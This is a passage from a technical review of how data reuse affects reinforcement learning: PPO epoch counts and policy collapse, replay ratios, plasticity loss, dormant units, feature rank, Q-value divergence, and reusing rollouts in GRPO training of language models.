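| Hopper | 8 | 415 | 2,130 | 2,470 |
| Reacher | 4 | −6.76 | −4.25 | −4.09 |
| Reacher | 8 | −7.97 | −4.15 | −4.01 |
| Swimmer | 4 | 309 | 339 | 306 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 256 | 346 | 260 |

On Hopper and Reacher, the same number of passes did much less harm when the agent spread them over several rounds and mixed the batches. The collapse on these tasks therefore depended not only on heavy use of each transition but also on making all the passes in one round on a single batch. On Swimmer, however, training the critic on all batches was about as bad as running extra epochs, while training it only on the newest batch avoided the harm. This points to the critic, but the older batches also contain outdated return targets, which could themselves do damage. Montenegro and colleagues did not try separate epoch counts for the policy and the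 critic, as in PPG, which would test the critic's role more directly.

### A policy that ignores the state

PPO can also fail after a long period of successful training. Dohare and colleagues described this in several papers from 2021 onwards, including *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024). On simulated locomotion tasks, PPO agents learned to walk well and then got worse over tens of millions of steps, even though they always trained on fresh data. Part of the problem was the Adam optimizer. By default, Adam averages gradients over roughly the last ten updates but squared gradients over roughly the last 1,000, so it can take far too large a step when the gradients suddenly grow. Shortening the squared-gradient average to match the other reduced the decline.

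Moalla and colleagues studied changes inside the policy network and used the number of epochs to speed them up. They trained PPO with 4, 6 or 8 epochs on six Atari games, and with 10, 15 or 20 on four MuJoCo tasks. They kept the learning rate constant throughout training and used the same rate for all epoch counts. They ran five seeds per setting, gave the actor and the critic separate networks, and tested both tanh and ReLU units on MuJoCo.

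In all the games and tasks, the inputs to the units of the policy's last hidden layer (the pre-activations) kept growing. Feature rank eventually declined in five of the six games and in seven of the eight combinations of MuJoCo task and unit type. More epochs made the pre-activations grow faster and the rank fall sooner. Returns collapsed in three of the games and three of the MuJoCo tasks. In Q*bert, rank did not decline and returns did not collapse, apart from one run that failed at the start.

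Growing pre-activations can be easy to miss because the size of the features can stay the same as more ReLU units output zero. In a collapsed Atari agent, nearly all 512 units in the last hidden layer output zero in every state. The policy's output then depended only on the constant bias terms, so its action probabilities were the same whatever was on the screen.

After the collapse, the policy's average entropy, or randomness, is high because the action probabilities are close to uniform. High entropy can look like healthy exploration, so Moalla and colleagues also measured how much the action probabilities varied between states, and found that this variance fell to zero.

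The critic does not seem to have caused the collapse in most cases. On Phoenix, its feature rank was still high when the policy failed. In most environments, the critic deteriorated only after the policy's returns had fallen, when the agent was receiving fewer rewards. On Gravitar, a game with very few rewards, the critic deteriorated before the policy's returns fell.

Clipping also failed near the collapse, when the probabilities of some actions fell far below the clipping limit within a single round. On MuJoCo the ratios became so extreme that Moalla and colleagues capped them at 10¹² and 10⁻¹² before averaging. Their model with a single live feature predicts this interference, since an update for one state moves the probabilities in all the others. As long as the network had a high rank and moderate pre-activations, they found no clear relation between the quality of its features and the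 size of the violations. On Atari, the link appeared only when the rank fell to single digits. Poor features may therefore explain why clipping fails during a collapse, but not the smaller violations in healthy training.

The agents did not recover. The gain in PPO's objective during each round shrank towards zero, while the policy network's capacity loss, the error left after fitting a new target, rose sharply. Entropy was high, meaning the agents still tried many different actions, so a lack of varied data is an unlikely explanation and a loss of plasticity fits better. The critic's capacity loss was a less reliable sign of collapse. On Phoenix, it ended up higher in agents that had not collapsed than in those that had.

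PPO with the standard four epochs also collapsed when training ran long enough. Moalla and colleagues saw this on Phoenix when they trained for 200 million frames instead of 100 million, and on another game, NameThisGame. They conclude that more epochs make the collapse come earlier, so on these games, using fewer epochs only delays it.

One possible reason is that the damage depends on the total number of updates. An Atari agent running eight epochs makes 32 updates per batch, or about a million over 100 million frames. An agent running four epochs takes 200 million frames to make the same number. But the longer run also includes more batches and more policy changes, and the experiments do not separate these effects.

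### Penalising changes in the features

To test whether the features were responsible, Moalla and colleagues added a penalty called Proximal Feature Optimization, or PFO. Much as clipping does for action probabilities, PFO keeps the last hidden layer's pre-activations z close to their values under the policy that collected the batch:

$$L_{\text{PFO}}=\mathbb{E}_s\left[\lVert z_\theta(s)-z_{\text{old}}(s)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

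The penalty applies to the inputs of the units because a ReLU unit that outputs zero passes no gradient back from its output. Moalla and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient, without tuning it, to the power of ten that made the penalty about as large as the PPO objective. The coefficient was 1 on Atari and for tanh units on MuJoCo, and 10 for ReLU units on MuJoCo.

They tested PFO on the games where collapse had been worst, with 15 runs per game covering all three epoch counts. On Phoenix and NameThisGame, PFO kept the pre-activations smaller, reduced the number of inactive units and raised feature rank. No run with PFO collapsed on these games, and the best returns rose slightly. Capacity loss was lower on average, although in some Phoenix runs it was higher by the end than in agents without PFO that had collapsed early.

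PFO also reduced violations of the clipping limits, which Moalla and colleagues measured by dividing the average probability ratio above the upper limit by the average below the lower one. With a clip range of 0.1, an agent that only just crosses both limits scores 1.1/0.9, or about 1.2. PFO reduced the largest scores the most.

The other interventions were less reliable. Letting the actor and the critic share all but their output layers prevented the collapse on Phoenix and NameThisGame, but ruined performance on Gravitar. To test whether sparse rewards were the cause, Moalla and colleagues randomly hid 90% of the rewards on Phoenix, and sharing layers became harmful there too. Resetting Adam's running averages after each batch, or making its average of squared gradients decay faster, improved feature rank on Atari but was not enough to prevent a collapse.

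PFO's success supports the idea that changes in the features contribute to the collapse. But keeping the features close to their old values also limits how much the policy can change during a round, so the improvement could partly come from smaller policy steps, which can help even when the network has not lost plasticity.

### Plateaus from steps that are too large

*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) explains why PPO's returns can stop improving while the network can still learn. It treats a whole round of PPO as one step of noisy gradient descent. The step size is how much the policy changes during the round. The noise comes from the difference between what raises PPO's objective on the batch and what would raise the true expected return.

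They illustrate the idea by minimising xᵀx over 50 variables, adding noise with a standard deviation of 3/√50 to each part of the gradient. The height of the resulting plateau follows from a short calculation. With step size η, a step turns each variable x into (1 − 2η)x minus η times the noise. Once the shrinkage and the noise balance, the typical distance from the optimum is

$$\sqrt{\frac{9\eta}{4(1-\eta)}}$$

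| Step size η | Steps to reduce the initial distance tenfold, without noise | Final distance with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | about 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | about 114 | 0.15 |

Large steps get close to the optimum quickly but then keep jumping around it. Smaller steps reduce the final distance. Averaging each gradient over more samples also reduces it by lowering the noise, and four times as many samples halve the distance at any step size.

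In PPO, a wider clip range or more epochs makes the policy step larger. Most of Beukman and colleagues' experiments use PPO-EWMA, a variant by Hilton and colleagues that controls the step more finely. It clips the policy relative to a moving average of recent policies, whose average age in minibatch updates is

$$\frac{1}{1-\beta}-1$$

where β is the share of the old average that each update keeps. If β = 1024/1025, the average age is 1,024 updates. Ordinary PPO with eight epochs of 256 minibatches has about the same average, because its reference policy ages from 0 to 2,048 updates during a round. An older reference holds the policy back more.

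The main experiments used 512 simulated robot bodies that had to move to a target. By default, 2,048 copies of the environment ran for 256 steps each, producing a batch of 524,288 transitions. PPO trained on each batch for eight epochs of 32 minibatches. Agents with a very recent reference policy improved quickly but plateaued well below the best achievable success rate. Their policies still changed a lot in every round, and their gradients stayed large, as in the noisy optimisation problem.

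Beukman and colleagues then loaded the networks of stalled agents and continued training with an older reference policy. The agents immediately began improving again and eventually did as well as agents that had used the stronger restriction from the start. When they made the opposite change to agents that were performing well, performance fell to the lower plateau. The stalled networks could still learn and the agents could still collect useful data, so lost plasticity did not cause the stall.

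Agents with a reference policy only eight updates old did much worse than those with a suitable reference, and tuning Adam's learning rate did not fix this. The gap remained at every learning rate, whether or not the rate fell to zero during training. The best learning rate was roughly the same for all reference ages. The size of each weight update and the total change in the policy over a round are therefore separate problems, at least on these tasks.

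When agents only weakly restricted changes to the policy, more epochs made them stall earlier. A stronger restriction partly prevented this, but it slowed learning when there were few epochs. Many epochs could help even with a clip range of zero. The policy can still change in that case because clipping removes a sample's gradient only after its probability has passed the limit, and Adam's momentum can carry the policy further.

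Agents trained on larger batches also tolerate weaker restrictions, as the analogy predicts. Beukman and colleagues combine the two influences in a ratio: the amount of data in a batch divided by the KL divergence between the new policy and the one that collected the batch (a measure of how much the action probabilities have changed). The agent stalls early if this ratio is too low, and learns too slowly to finish within its training budget if it is too high. The best ratio rose with the length of training, so a number of epochs that suits a short run can be too high for a long one.

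Beukman and colleagues prefer to run more copies of the environment while keeping the minibatch size and learning rate the same. This makes each batch larger, so the policy that restricts the updates becomes older, measured in environment steps. The agent makes more updates on each batch without using any transition more often. On a set of difficult robotics tasks, earlier researchers had used minibatches of 98,304 transitions. Beukman and colleagues reduced them to 16,384, giving six times as many updates per batch, and PPO did much better.

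The most extreme test used Kinetix, a large collection of generated two-dimensional physics tasks. With 2,048 copies of the environment, the standard agent stopped improving within ten billion steps and later got worse. With 1,048,576 copies, running on 128 GPUs, performance kept improving up to a trillion steps. Both runs used eight epochs per batch, but the larger run made 8,192 updates on each batch instead of 256, with minibatches 16 times as large and a learning rate four times as high. Making many updates on each batch is therefore not harmful in itself if the batch is large enough.

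The test with stalled checkpoints used only the robot tasks, so the later decline of the standard Kinetix agent might still involve lost plasticity. Beukman and colleagues did not measure feature rank or capacity loss, and limited their analysis to tasks with frequent rewards. Their results show that PPO can stall for reasons other than lost plasticity, but they don't show how often this happens in other settings.

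### Observations that would separate the explanations

More epochs worsened results both for the agents that collapsed in Moalla and colleagues' experiments and for those that stalled in Beukman and colleagues', so a drop in returns cannot identify the cause. Continuing training from a checkpoint of the failing agent would give better evidence, because the two explanations imply different outcomes.

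| Test or measurement | Policy steps too large for the noise | Policy network has lost plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the policy more strongly | Returns soon start to rise | Returns stay low |
| Collect much larger batches | Returns rise | Returns change little |
| Copy the policy's behaviour into a fresh network and keep the settings | Returns end at the same plateau | Returns rise above the old level |
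| Train the policy network on a new target | It learns about as well as a fresh network | It learns much worse |
| Measure how much the policy changes per round after returns stop rising | Changes stay large | Changes shrink |

Beukman and colleagues' robot agents match the middle column of the table on the first and last rows, while Moalla and colleagues' agents match the right-hand column on the last two. Neither group ran the other's main test on its own agents, and their batch sizes were very different. Moalla and colleagues' Atari agents each trained on 1,024 steps at a time, about a five-hundredth of the default batch on the robot tasks, so noise from the small batches could well have contributed to their decline.

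Once every unit in the last hidden layer outputs zero in every state, no gradient reaches the output weights or the earlier layers. Only the output biases can still learn, so neither a stronger restriction on policy steps nor a larger batch can repair the network. Testing a checkpoint from shortly before this point would be more informative. If a stronger restriction restored learning there, oversized policy steps would be the likely cause of the later damage to the features. A failure to restore it would be harder to interpret, because the problem could also lie in the critic or in poor exploration.

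Montenegro and colleagues' results fit either explanation. Their window of older batches gives each round more data, and clipping relative to older policies can limit how far the policy moves, so the window changes both quantities that matter in Beukman and colleagues' account. The older batches could equally protect the features by adding more varied states. Montenegro and colleagues did not measure feature rank or capacity loss, or try to revive the collapsed agents, so it is unclear whether those agents had lost the ability to learn.

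## What measurements during training reveal

In agents with a replay buffer, researchers have tracked error on held-out transitions, dormant units, feature rank, the size of the Q-values and plasticity itself to see which accompany failure. A quantity can predict failure without causing it, so the most useful studies also change the quantity and check whether returns change.

### Error on held-out transitions

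Li and colleagues first tested other explanations for why a high replay ratio is harmful. They recorded the data from a SAC agent that used resets and a replay ratio of 9, then trained new SAC agents on the recording at several ratios. The new agents received the data gradually, as in normal training, but did not influence what it contained. The main task was fish-swim from the Control Suite, run with eight seeds.

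| Training data | Explanation removed | Did higher ratios still hurt? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | None | Yes |
| The recording, in its original order | The agent collects poor data | Yes |
| The recording, shuffled beforehand | The mix of data shifts during training | Yes |

Neither poor data nor a shifting mix of data can fully explain the harm. But even when the data is shuffled, the bootstrapped targets still change as the networks learn.

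To look for overestimates of unseen actions, Li and colleagues measured a Q-gap, the average Q-value of the policy's own actions minus that of the recorded actions. Their critics normalised the features in the last layer, which probably prevented the explosive growth seen after priming. On some tasks the Q-gap tracked the loss in performance. On fish-swim, performance fell although the gap was similar at all ratios, so high ratios can do harm that the Q-gap does not show, even when the critic normalises its features.

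The TD error on held-out transitions was a better guide. On fish-swim it rose with the replay ratio, while the error on the training data fell, except at a ratio of 20. Li and colleagues used each measure to choose among agents with ratios of 1, 3, 9 and 20, and ranked the chosen agent's return from 1 (best) to 4. Choosing at random would give an average rank of 2.5.

| Measure used to choose the agent | Average rank, fish-swim | Average rank, seven tasks |
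|---|---|---|
| Q-gap | 2.28 | 1.82 |
| Error of the Q-values relative to true returns | 2.22 | 1.70 |
| TD error on training data | 2.44 | 1.70 |
| TD error on held-out data | 1.36 | 1.61 |

Held-out error was clearly the best guide on fish-swim, but across seven tasks it led the next two measures by only about 0.1, with standard errors of 0.05. The test is also weak where returns fall steadily as the ratio rises, because anything else that rises with the ratio would be an equally good guide, whether or not it does any damage.

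Comparing methods at the same high ratio avoids this problem. Weight decay, dropout, resets and two kinds of normalisation all reduced SAC's held-out error, and the methods with the lowest error were usually among the best in normal training. No single method was best on every task, so Li and colleagues built AVTD, which trains five differently regularised agents on one shared buffer and lets the one with the lowest held-out error act. The buffer has to be shared because a successful agent would otherwise collect larger rewards, which would increase its TD error. Over 13 tasks, AVTD ranked 3.15 on average among seven methods, compared with 3.60 for the best single regulariser and 4.96 for a version that chose by the Q-gap. On fish-swim, choosing by training error favoured the agent without regularisation and led to worse returns. AVTD failed on one task, acrobot-swingup, where it chose a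 poor regulariser.

Held-out error is useful for choosing settings, but Li and colleagues say that it cannot establish overfitting by itself. Wrong estimates for untried actions also enter the held-out targets, so the error can rise even if the network has memorised nothing. Still, a low training error with a high held-out error looks more like overfitting than do the large training errors that Hussing and colleagues found in diverged critics.

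### Dormant units

Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant units in DQN agents grew throughout training on Atari, and grew faster at higher replay ratios. Two comparisons suggest that moving targets are the main cause. In image classification, the share fell when the labels stayed fixed and jumped each time the researchers shuffled them. In DQN agents that learned from a fixed dataset, the share rose with the usual bootstrapped targets, even without new data, but fell with fixed random targets.

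Units that became dormant mostly stayed dormant, and removing them during training did not affect performance. Any harm must therefore come from what the network can no longer learn. Sokar and colleagues took a DQN network with many dormant units and trained it to reproduce the outputs of a successful agent. The network got worse as training went on, while a newly initialised one kept improving. But as with the buffer transplant, the old network differed from the new one in more than its dormant units.

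Their method for recycling dormant units, ReDo, makes a more specific change. At regular intervals it does the following.

1. It computes every unit's dormancy score and selects the units at or below a threshold, usually 0.1.
2. It gives each selected unit new random incoming weights, drawn as at the start of training.
3. It sets the unit's outgoing weights to zero.

If a unit was completely silent, this doesn't change the network's output. But the unit can now respond to some inputs, so its outgoing weights receive gradients and it can start to contribute.

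Sokar and colleagues tested ReDo on 17 games at replay ratios of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, with 10 million frames per run instead of the usual 200 million. DQN's performance collapsed as the ratio rose, but adding ReDo let the agent benefit from the extra updates. The pattern was similar with three-step targets, with a different network architecture, and for a version of DrQ on Atari 100k at ratios up to 8.

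Other changes helped less than ReDo. At a ratio of 1, cutting the learning rate to a quarter reduced dormancy and improved scores, but many units still became dormant, and ReDo at the normal learning rate did better. Making the network two or four times as wide left the share of dormant units about the same and improved scores only slightly. ReDo also outperformed periodic resets and weight decay.

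These results are good evidence that a lack of usable units limits DQN at high ratios. It's less certain that the benefit depends on replacing dormant units in particular, because a network with few dormant units might also learn faster with some fresh ones. Recycling randomly chosen units made performance collapse, but it also destroyed units the network was using, so this comparison can't show whether the replaced units need to be dormant.

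Dormancy seems to matter less for SAC. Klein and colleagues describe ReDo's gains with SAC as less pronounced than on Atari. In a comparison of ReDo, resets and weight decay on two MuJoCo tasks, only ReDo did not make SAC worse.

### Feature rank

Kumar and colleagues had linked falling feature rank to poor performance in agents that learn from bootstrapped targets. Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) tested this link on a much larger scale in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*. Their agents learned offline, an extreme form of data reuse because no new data arrive.

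When Gulcehre and colleagues varied only the learning rate of a single algorithm, Atari agents with a higher rank had higher scores. When they included more models and settings, the relationship disappeared and almost reversed. Some agents with a collapsed rank scored as well as the best agents in the narrower comparison, and some with a high rank performed poorly.

The learning rate shows how this can happen. In a typical DQN run with ReLU units, rank went through three phases:

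1. It dropped within a handful of updates, while the agent learned simple behaviour.
2. It rose and levelled off as the agent learned more complex behaviour and its returns improved.
3. If training went on long enough, it often collapsed again, many units died and returns usually fell.

Agents with a very low learning rate were still in the first phase at the end of training and had learned too little, while those with a very high one had already reached the third phase and lost some of their ability to learn. Both groups had a low rank, so a single measurement of rank can't distinguish them.

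The type of unit also matters. Gulcehre and colleagues compared networks with above-median rank to the rest across 256 configurations of DQN on two games.

| Units | Difference in normalised score, Asterix | Difference in normalised score, Gravitar |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.089 | 1.146 |
| tanh | 0.009 | 0.185 |

Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the rank by about 67 on average, more than any other change tested, but a higher rank did not reliably improve performance. The dead units in the third phase may explain why rank was more informative for ReLU networks, since tanh units cannot die in the same way.

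Rank is still useful as a warning sign because, according to Klein and colleagues, a collapse to a very small value reliably identifies agents that underfit at the end of training. Gulcehre and colleagues found no sign of overfitting in their offline agents, even after long training. Their results therefore do not support the idea that repeated training on a fixed dataset harms an agent mainly by making it memorise the data, at least with datasets this large.

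### Growth of the Q-values

Bu and colleagues asked which measurement gives the earliest warning that a critic will diverge. They compared the Walker2d and Ant runs described earlier, which had a replay ratio of 4. Within each task, the runs differed only in their random seeds, which avoided much of the confusion in broad sweeps.

The paper's main signal of divergence is the slope of log₁₀|Q| between steps 5,000 and 15,000, where |Q| is the average size of the Q-values on the training data. When runs were compared in pairs, the one that diverged first had the steeper slope in 78% of pairs on Walker2d and 98% on Ant, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

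Several measurements at step 15,000 were also used to predict whether a run would diverge by step 80,000. Each score in the table is the probability that a run that diverges receives a higher predicted risk than one that doesn't.

| Measurement at step 15,000 | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the Q-values | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Size of the Q-values | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Fall in feature rank since learning began | 0.79 | 0.94 |
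| Share of dormant units | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Bu and colleagues predicted each run from a model fitted to the others, which pushes the score of an uninformative measurement below 0.5. The low scores for dormant units therefore do not mean that dormancy protects a critic. Feature rank may still be relevant, since it predicted divergence about as well as the Q-values did, at least on Walker2d.

The warning comes early, since the Q-values of diverging Walker2d runs still had to grow by a median factor of 122 after step 15,000. Stopping the runs with the fastest growth saved 9.9% of the total computation, even after counting the runs stopped needlessly. The signal was somewhat weaker in Walker2d runs that Bu and colleagues collected after fixing their method, where it ordered 75% of pairs correctly.

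Bu and colleagues also argue that agents can learn despite collapsed features, because their HalfCheetah agents kept improving with most of the critic's units dormant. But each of the critic's layers had 2,048 units, and a quarter of that is still twice the width of a standard SAC layer. A narrow network with the same share of dormant units might do worse. The result also covers only 60,000 steps. When four of these agents trained for 200,000 steps, one agent's Q-values grew past 1,000, and its return fell from a best of 932 to −355.

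The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that growing Q-values are not recoverable, is weaker. Bu and colleagues stopped a run as soon as its critic loss or Q-values passed a limit, so they could not see whether it would have recovered. Eight Ant runs had a longer time limit of 200,000 steps. Four diverged early. In the other four, the Q-values rose to between 8,000 and 70,000 and then fell below 400 without intervention, but in three of those four they were growing again by the end.

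Runs that diverged in this study did not always perform worse than those that did not. On Walker2d, the median best return was 486 for the runs that diverged and 424 for the others. No Ant run at this ratio had a positive return within 80,000 steps, so the best predictions came from a task the agents had not learned.

The settings were also unusual, as the agents had very wide critics without normalisation and used minibatches of 2,048. At a ratio of 4, each transition is drawn 8,192 times on average, 32 times as often as in standard SAC. For TD3, early growth predicted divergence no better than chance. Early growth is therefore best supported as a signal for large SAC critics without normalisation, and only for comparing runs with the same settings.

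### Measured plasticity and final returns

A direct test of plasticity should be more informative than dormancy or rank. In their study of SAC with noisy observations and actions, Bordne and Biedenkapp averaged the critic's measured plasticity over each run and compared that average with the run's final score. Each comparison pooled all four versions of SAC and all three replay ratios.

On quadruped-run, most agents that did no better than random had lost nearly all their plasticity, and more noise increased the number of these agents. On humanoid-walk, the relationship was weaker, and many agents failed under strong noise despite only a mild loss of plasticity. On walker-run, the relationship was slightly negative, and noise made critics more plastic on average, perhaps because it stopped them from settling early on simple behaviour.

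The strong relationship between plasticity and returns on quadruped-run is hard to interpret because it mixes different methods. Resets restore plasticity by design, but they also clear inflated Q-values, so agents with resets could have both high plasticity and high returns even if only the Q-values affected returns. The averages also cover the whole run, so they do not show whether plasticity fell before or after learning went wrong.

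Separate curves over time show that the loss of plasticity was greatest early in training. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* had found the same in agents that learn from images. Early measurements may therefore be more useful than an average over the run.

### Why correlations cannot settle the cause

Within a single run, almost everything changes with time. If the share of dormant units rises steadily from 5% to 50% while returns rise steadily from 100 to 900, the two are almost perfectly correlated, even though dormancy has not improved the agent. Comparing different runs avoids this problem, but a setting such as the learning rate can affect both the measurement and the return. Gulcehre and colleagues show this in a causal diagram where the settings and hidden factors, such as dead units and the size of the weights, influence both rank and performance.

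Comparing seeds with identical settings, as Bu and colleagues did, removes differences in settings but not the hidden factors. In their runs, Q-values and feature rank changed together. To find out which changed first, they examined 24 diverging runs with frequent measurements. Rank departed from its earlier level in 14 of them, typically 500 steps after the Q-values did. But measurements were 500 steps apart, and at ratios of 8 or more the critic was updated at least 4,000 times in that interval, so the order is suggestive at best. Failure can also come first and change the measurements, as in most of the PPO agents, whose critics lost rank only after returns had fallen.

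Interventions give better evidence, but most change more than one thing. Nobody can set feature rank directly, so researchers change it through the activation function, the learning rate or an extra loss term, each of which has other effects. ReDo targets dormant units and also raises feature rank. In the Walker2d runs of Bu and colleagues, layer normalisation slowed the growth of the Q-values, kept feature rank high and nearly eliminated dormant units. Among the pairs of runs in which neither critic diverged, agents with layer normalisation ended with about a third of the return of those without it. If returns had improved instead, any of these changes could have been the cause.

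It is also hard to tell from a general-purpose regulariser's success which problem it solved, even if it was designed for a particular one. In *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024), Nauman and colleagues compared over sixty regularised agents. In their survey, Klein and colleagues credit this work with showing that normalising features reduces overestimation, and that methods which work on the Control Suite do not always work on MetaWorld, a set of robot-arm tasks. They also report that spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, reduces overestimation more than taking the lower of two Q-values does. It also reduces dormant units more than some techniques designed for that purpose, including ReDo.

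### Does a high replay ratio cause plasticity loss?

In the April 2026 version of their survey, Klein and colleagues still judge that high replay ratios amplify plasticity loss but are unlikely to be its main cause. They note that a standard Double DQN agent, a DQN variant that overestimates action values less, also loses plasticity on Phoenix and Space Invaders without a high replay ratio. Other results are consistent with this, since dormant units accumulate in DQN at its default ratio of 0.25, and PPO can collapse with its usual four epochs if it trains for long enough.

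This judgement is about where plasticity loss comes from in general, and the ratio can still do harm. When Sokar and colleagues raised only the ratio, more units became dormant, so the extra updates caused additional damage. But lowering the ratio may only slow a process that moving targets would start anyway.

It is unclear how much of the harm at high replay ratios comes from lost plasticity and how much from bad value estimates. Klein and colleagues describe a loop connecting the two. Overestimates of untried actions produce large gradients, which make the weights grow, and larger weights lead to further overestimation. More updates on the same data strengthen the loop. Since large weights can also reduce plasticity, an agent in this loop may show every warning sign at once, and which appears first may depend on the task and the network.

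## Reusing rollouts when training language models

Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to improve how language models reason. The model is the policy, the text so far is the state, and the next token (a word or part of one) is the action. Typically, the model writes answers to maths or coding problems and a program checks them, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

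The most common algorithm is GRPO, a relative of PPO that has no critic. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the advantage of answer i depends on how its reward r compares with the others:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

In GRPO, if two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. GRPO has no value network or bootstrapped targets, so value divergence cannot explain any harm from reusing rollouts.

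Reusing rollouts is attractive because generating answers takes much longer than training on them. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), 1,000 training steps of a 32-billion-parameter model took 309 hours, including 223 for generating answers and 27 for updates. For a 7-billion-parameter model, increasing the updates per batch from one to four raised the total time only from 116 to 118 hours.

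### Repeating answers and repeating prompts

A training run can reuse the model's answers or only the prompts. If it trains for several epochs on the same answers, they become stale after the first update, as in PPO, because an earlier version of the model wrote them. If the model instead writes new answers to the same prompts, the data come from the current policy each time. The model may still overfit to those prompts, and it stops learning from any prompt that it always answers correctly.

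Many studies instead split a batch into minibatches and make one update on each. This uses each answer only once, but every minibatch after the first comes from a slightly older version of the model than the one being updated. Results for "updates per batch" can refer to this method or to repeated epochs.

### More updates on each batch of answers

The effect of extra epochs depends heavily on what limits the policy's movement. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) trained a small transformer to copy a sequence in reverse, rewarding it only if the whole output was right. One of the methods tested, DG, does not limit how far the policy can move from the one that wrote the answers. Its final error was 2.0% with one epoch per batch and 48.3% with four. On seven of eight related tasks with more frequent rewards, four epochs were worse than one, but by less than five percentage points.

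Kaddour's own method, TPO, gives the policy a fixed target for each group of answers:

$$q_i\propto p_i^{\text{old}}\,e^{u_i}$$

Here p is the answer's share of the group's probability when the model wrote it, and u is the answer's standardised score. If four answers each have a share of 25% and only one is correct, the target for the correct answer is 77%. Once the policy reaches the target, the gradient from this group is zero, so further epochs do not push the policy past it. On a task with eight-token sequences, TPO's error stayed below 2.3% at every setting from 1 to 16 epochs.

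GRPO with a penalty for moving away from the policy that generated the answers also worked with many epochs, but its results were erratic. Its error was 4.3% with one epoch, 37.6% with two, 6.3% with four, 3.3% with eight and 1.1% with sixteen. Clipping alone did not keep it stable. On seven-token sequences, removing the penalty but keeping the clipping raised the error from 14.5% to 66.6%.

These transformers had two layers and started from random weights, so the numbers may not apply to large pretrained models. Kaddour also compared TPO and GRPO on pretrained models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, but did not vary the number of epochs in those experiments.

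The Skywork team compared one, two and four updates per batch on a pretrained model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Each batch held 16 answers to each of 64 prompts. The team made multiple updates either by repeating the whole batch or by splitting it into minibatches. They tracked the policy's entropy, which is zero if the model always picks the same next token and 0.69 if it picks between two equally likely tokens.

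With two or four updates per batch of rollouts, entropy fell close to zero within a few training steps and test scores stopped improving consistently. With one update, scores rose more slowly but ended higher. This was true whether the extra updates came from repeating the batch or splitting it into minibatches. To check whether the noisier gradients of smaller minibatches were responsible, the team also trained with equally small batches and a single update on each. Entropy did not collapse in these runs, and they eventually outperformed the runs with several updates.

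Entropy still collapsed, possibly even faster, when the team increased the batch to 256 prompts and made four updates on 64 prompts each. This run used no answer twice, and each update used as much data as in the single-update baseline. The collapse therefore does not require repeated training on the same answers, and the team attributes it to stale data. With four updates per batch, adding a bonus for higher entropy whenever entropy fell below a target of 0.2 prevented the collapse and improved test scores, although entropy remained unstable. This suggests that the loss of entropy was partly responsible for the lower scores.

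*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found a more mixed effect. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, splitting each batch into one, two or four minibatches. The table shows results on five maths benchmarks, with 64 attempts per problem.

| Updates per batch | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.1% | 74.4% | 0.118 |
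| 2 | 44.8% | 73.2% | 0.023 |
| 4 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 0.018 |

Average accuracy rose slightly, but the share of problems the model solved at least once fell overall. That share dropped by nine percentage points on the Minerva benchmark but rose by seven on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. Rewards on the training problems rose much more than test accuracy, and the paper suggests that too many updates may cause overfitting. However, average test accuracy did not fall, so the clearer harm was a narrower range of answers.

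Extra updates can also increase entropy. When the same paper raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain more probability, entropy increased during training, and it increased faster with more updates per batch. More updates seem to strengthen whichever effect the algorithm already has on entropy.

Some reported collapses may also come from rounding errors. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, show that storing log-probabilities in a common 16-bit format, bfloat16, makes the probability ratios used for clipping too high on average. Good tokens then reach the upper limit too early and bad tokens reach the lower limit too late, and both effects reduce entropy. They trained Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, a benchmark where the model operates simulated apps, using DAPO, a GRPO variant that has the higher clipping limit.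 With more precise arithmetic, entropy rose instead of collapsing.

### Fresh answers to the same prompts

Models can train on the same prompts many times before test accuracy suffers. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models on maths problems with GRPO. They kept the total number of prompts processed the same, so more repeats meant fewer different prompts. Accuracy on held-out problems did not fall significantly with up to 25 repeats, but the model clearly overfitted with 100. The run with 100 repeats also had the smallest and least varied set of prompts, so the limit may depend on variety as well as repetition.

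*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* also found that a model trained on 616 prompts performed about as well as one trained on roughly 17,000. Entropy fell further with smaller prompt sets and, among sets of the same size, usually fell further when the prompts were more alike.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extreme case, in which a model trained on a single maths problem and wrote 1,024 new answers to it at every step. Accuracy on that problem levelled off before step 100, but test accuracy kept rising. Signs of overfitting appeared only after about 1,400 steps when the model trained on one problem and 1,800 when it trained on another. By then it had written more than 1.4 million answers. Its answers to the training problem then mixed correct calculations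 with long, unintelligible text in several languages, but its answers to test problems remained normal and accurate.

With a larger set of training problems, test accuracy instead started to drop before training accuracy had levelled off. So neither a plateau in training accuracy nor strange answers to a training problem is a reliable sign of when to stop training.

Petrenko and colleagues attribute results like the single-example one to abilities the model already has from pretraining. In their view, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to use good solutions it could already produce, so the prompts need not teach it much. If so, repetition would be riskier on tasks where the model has to discover something new.

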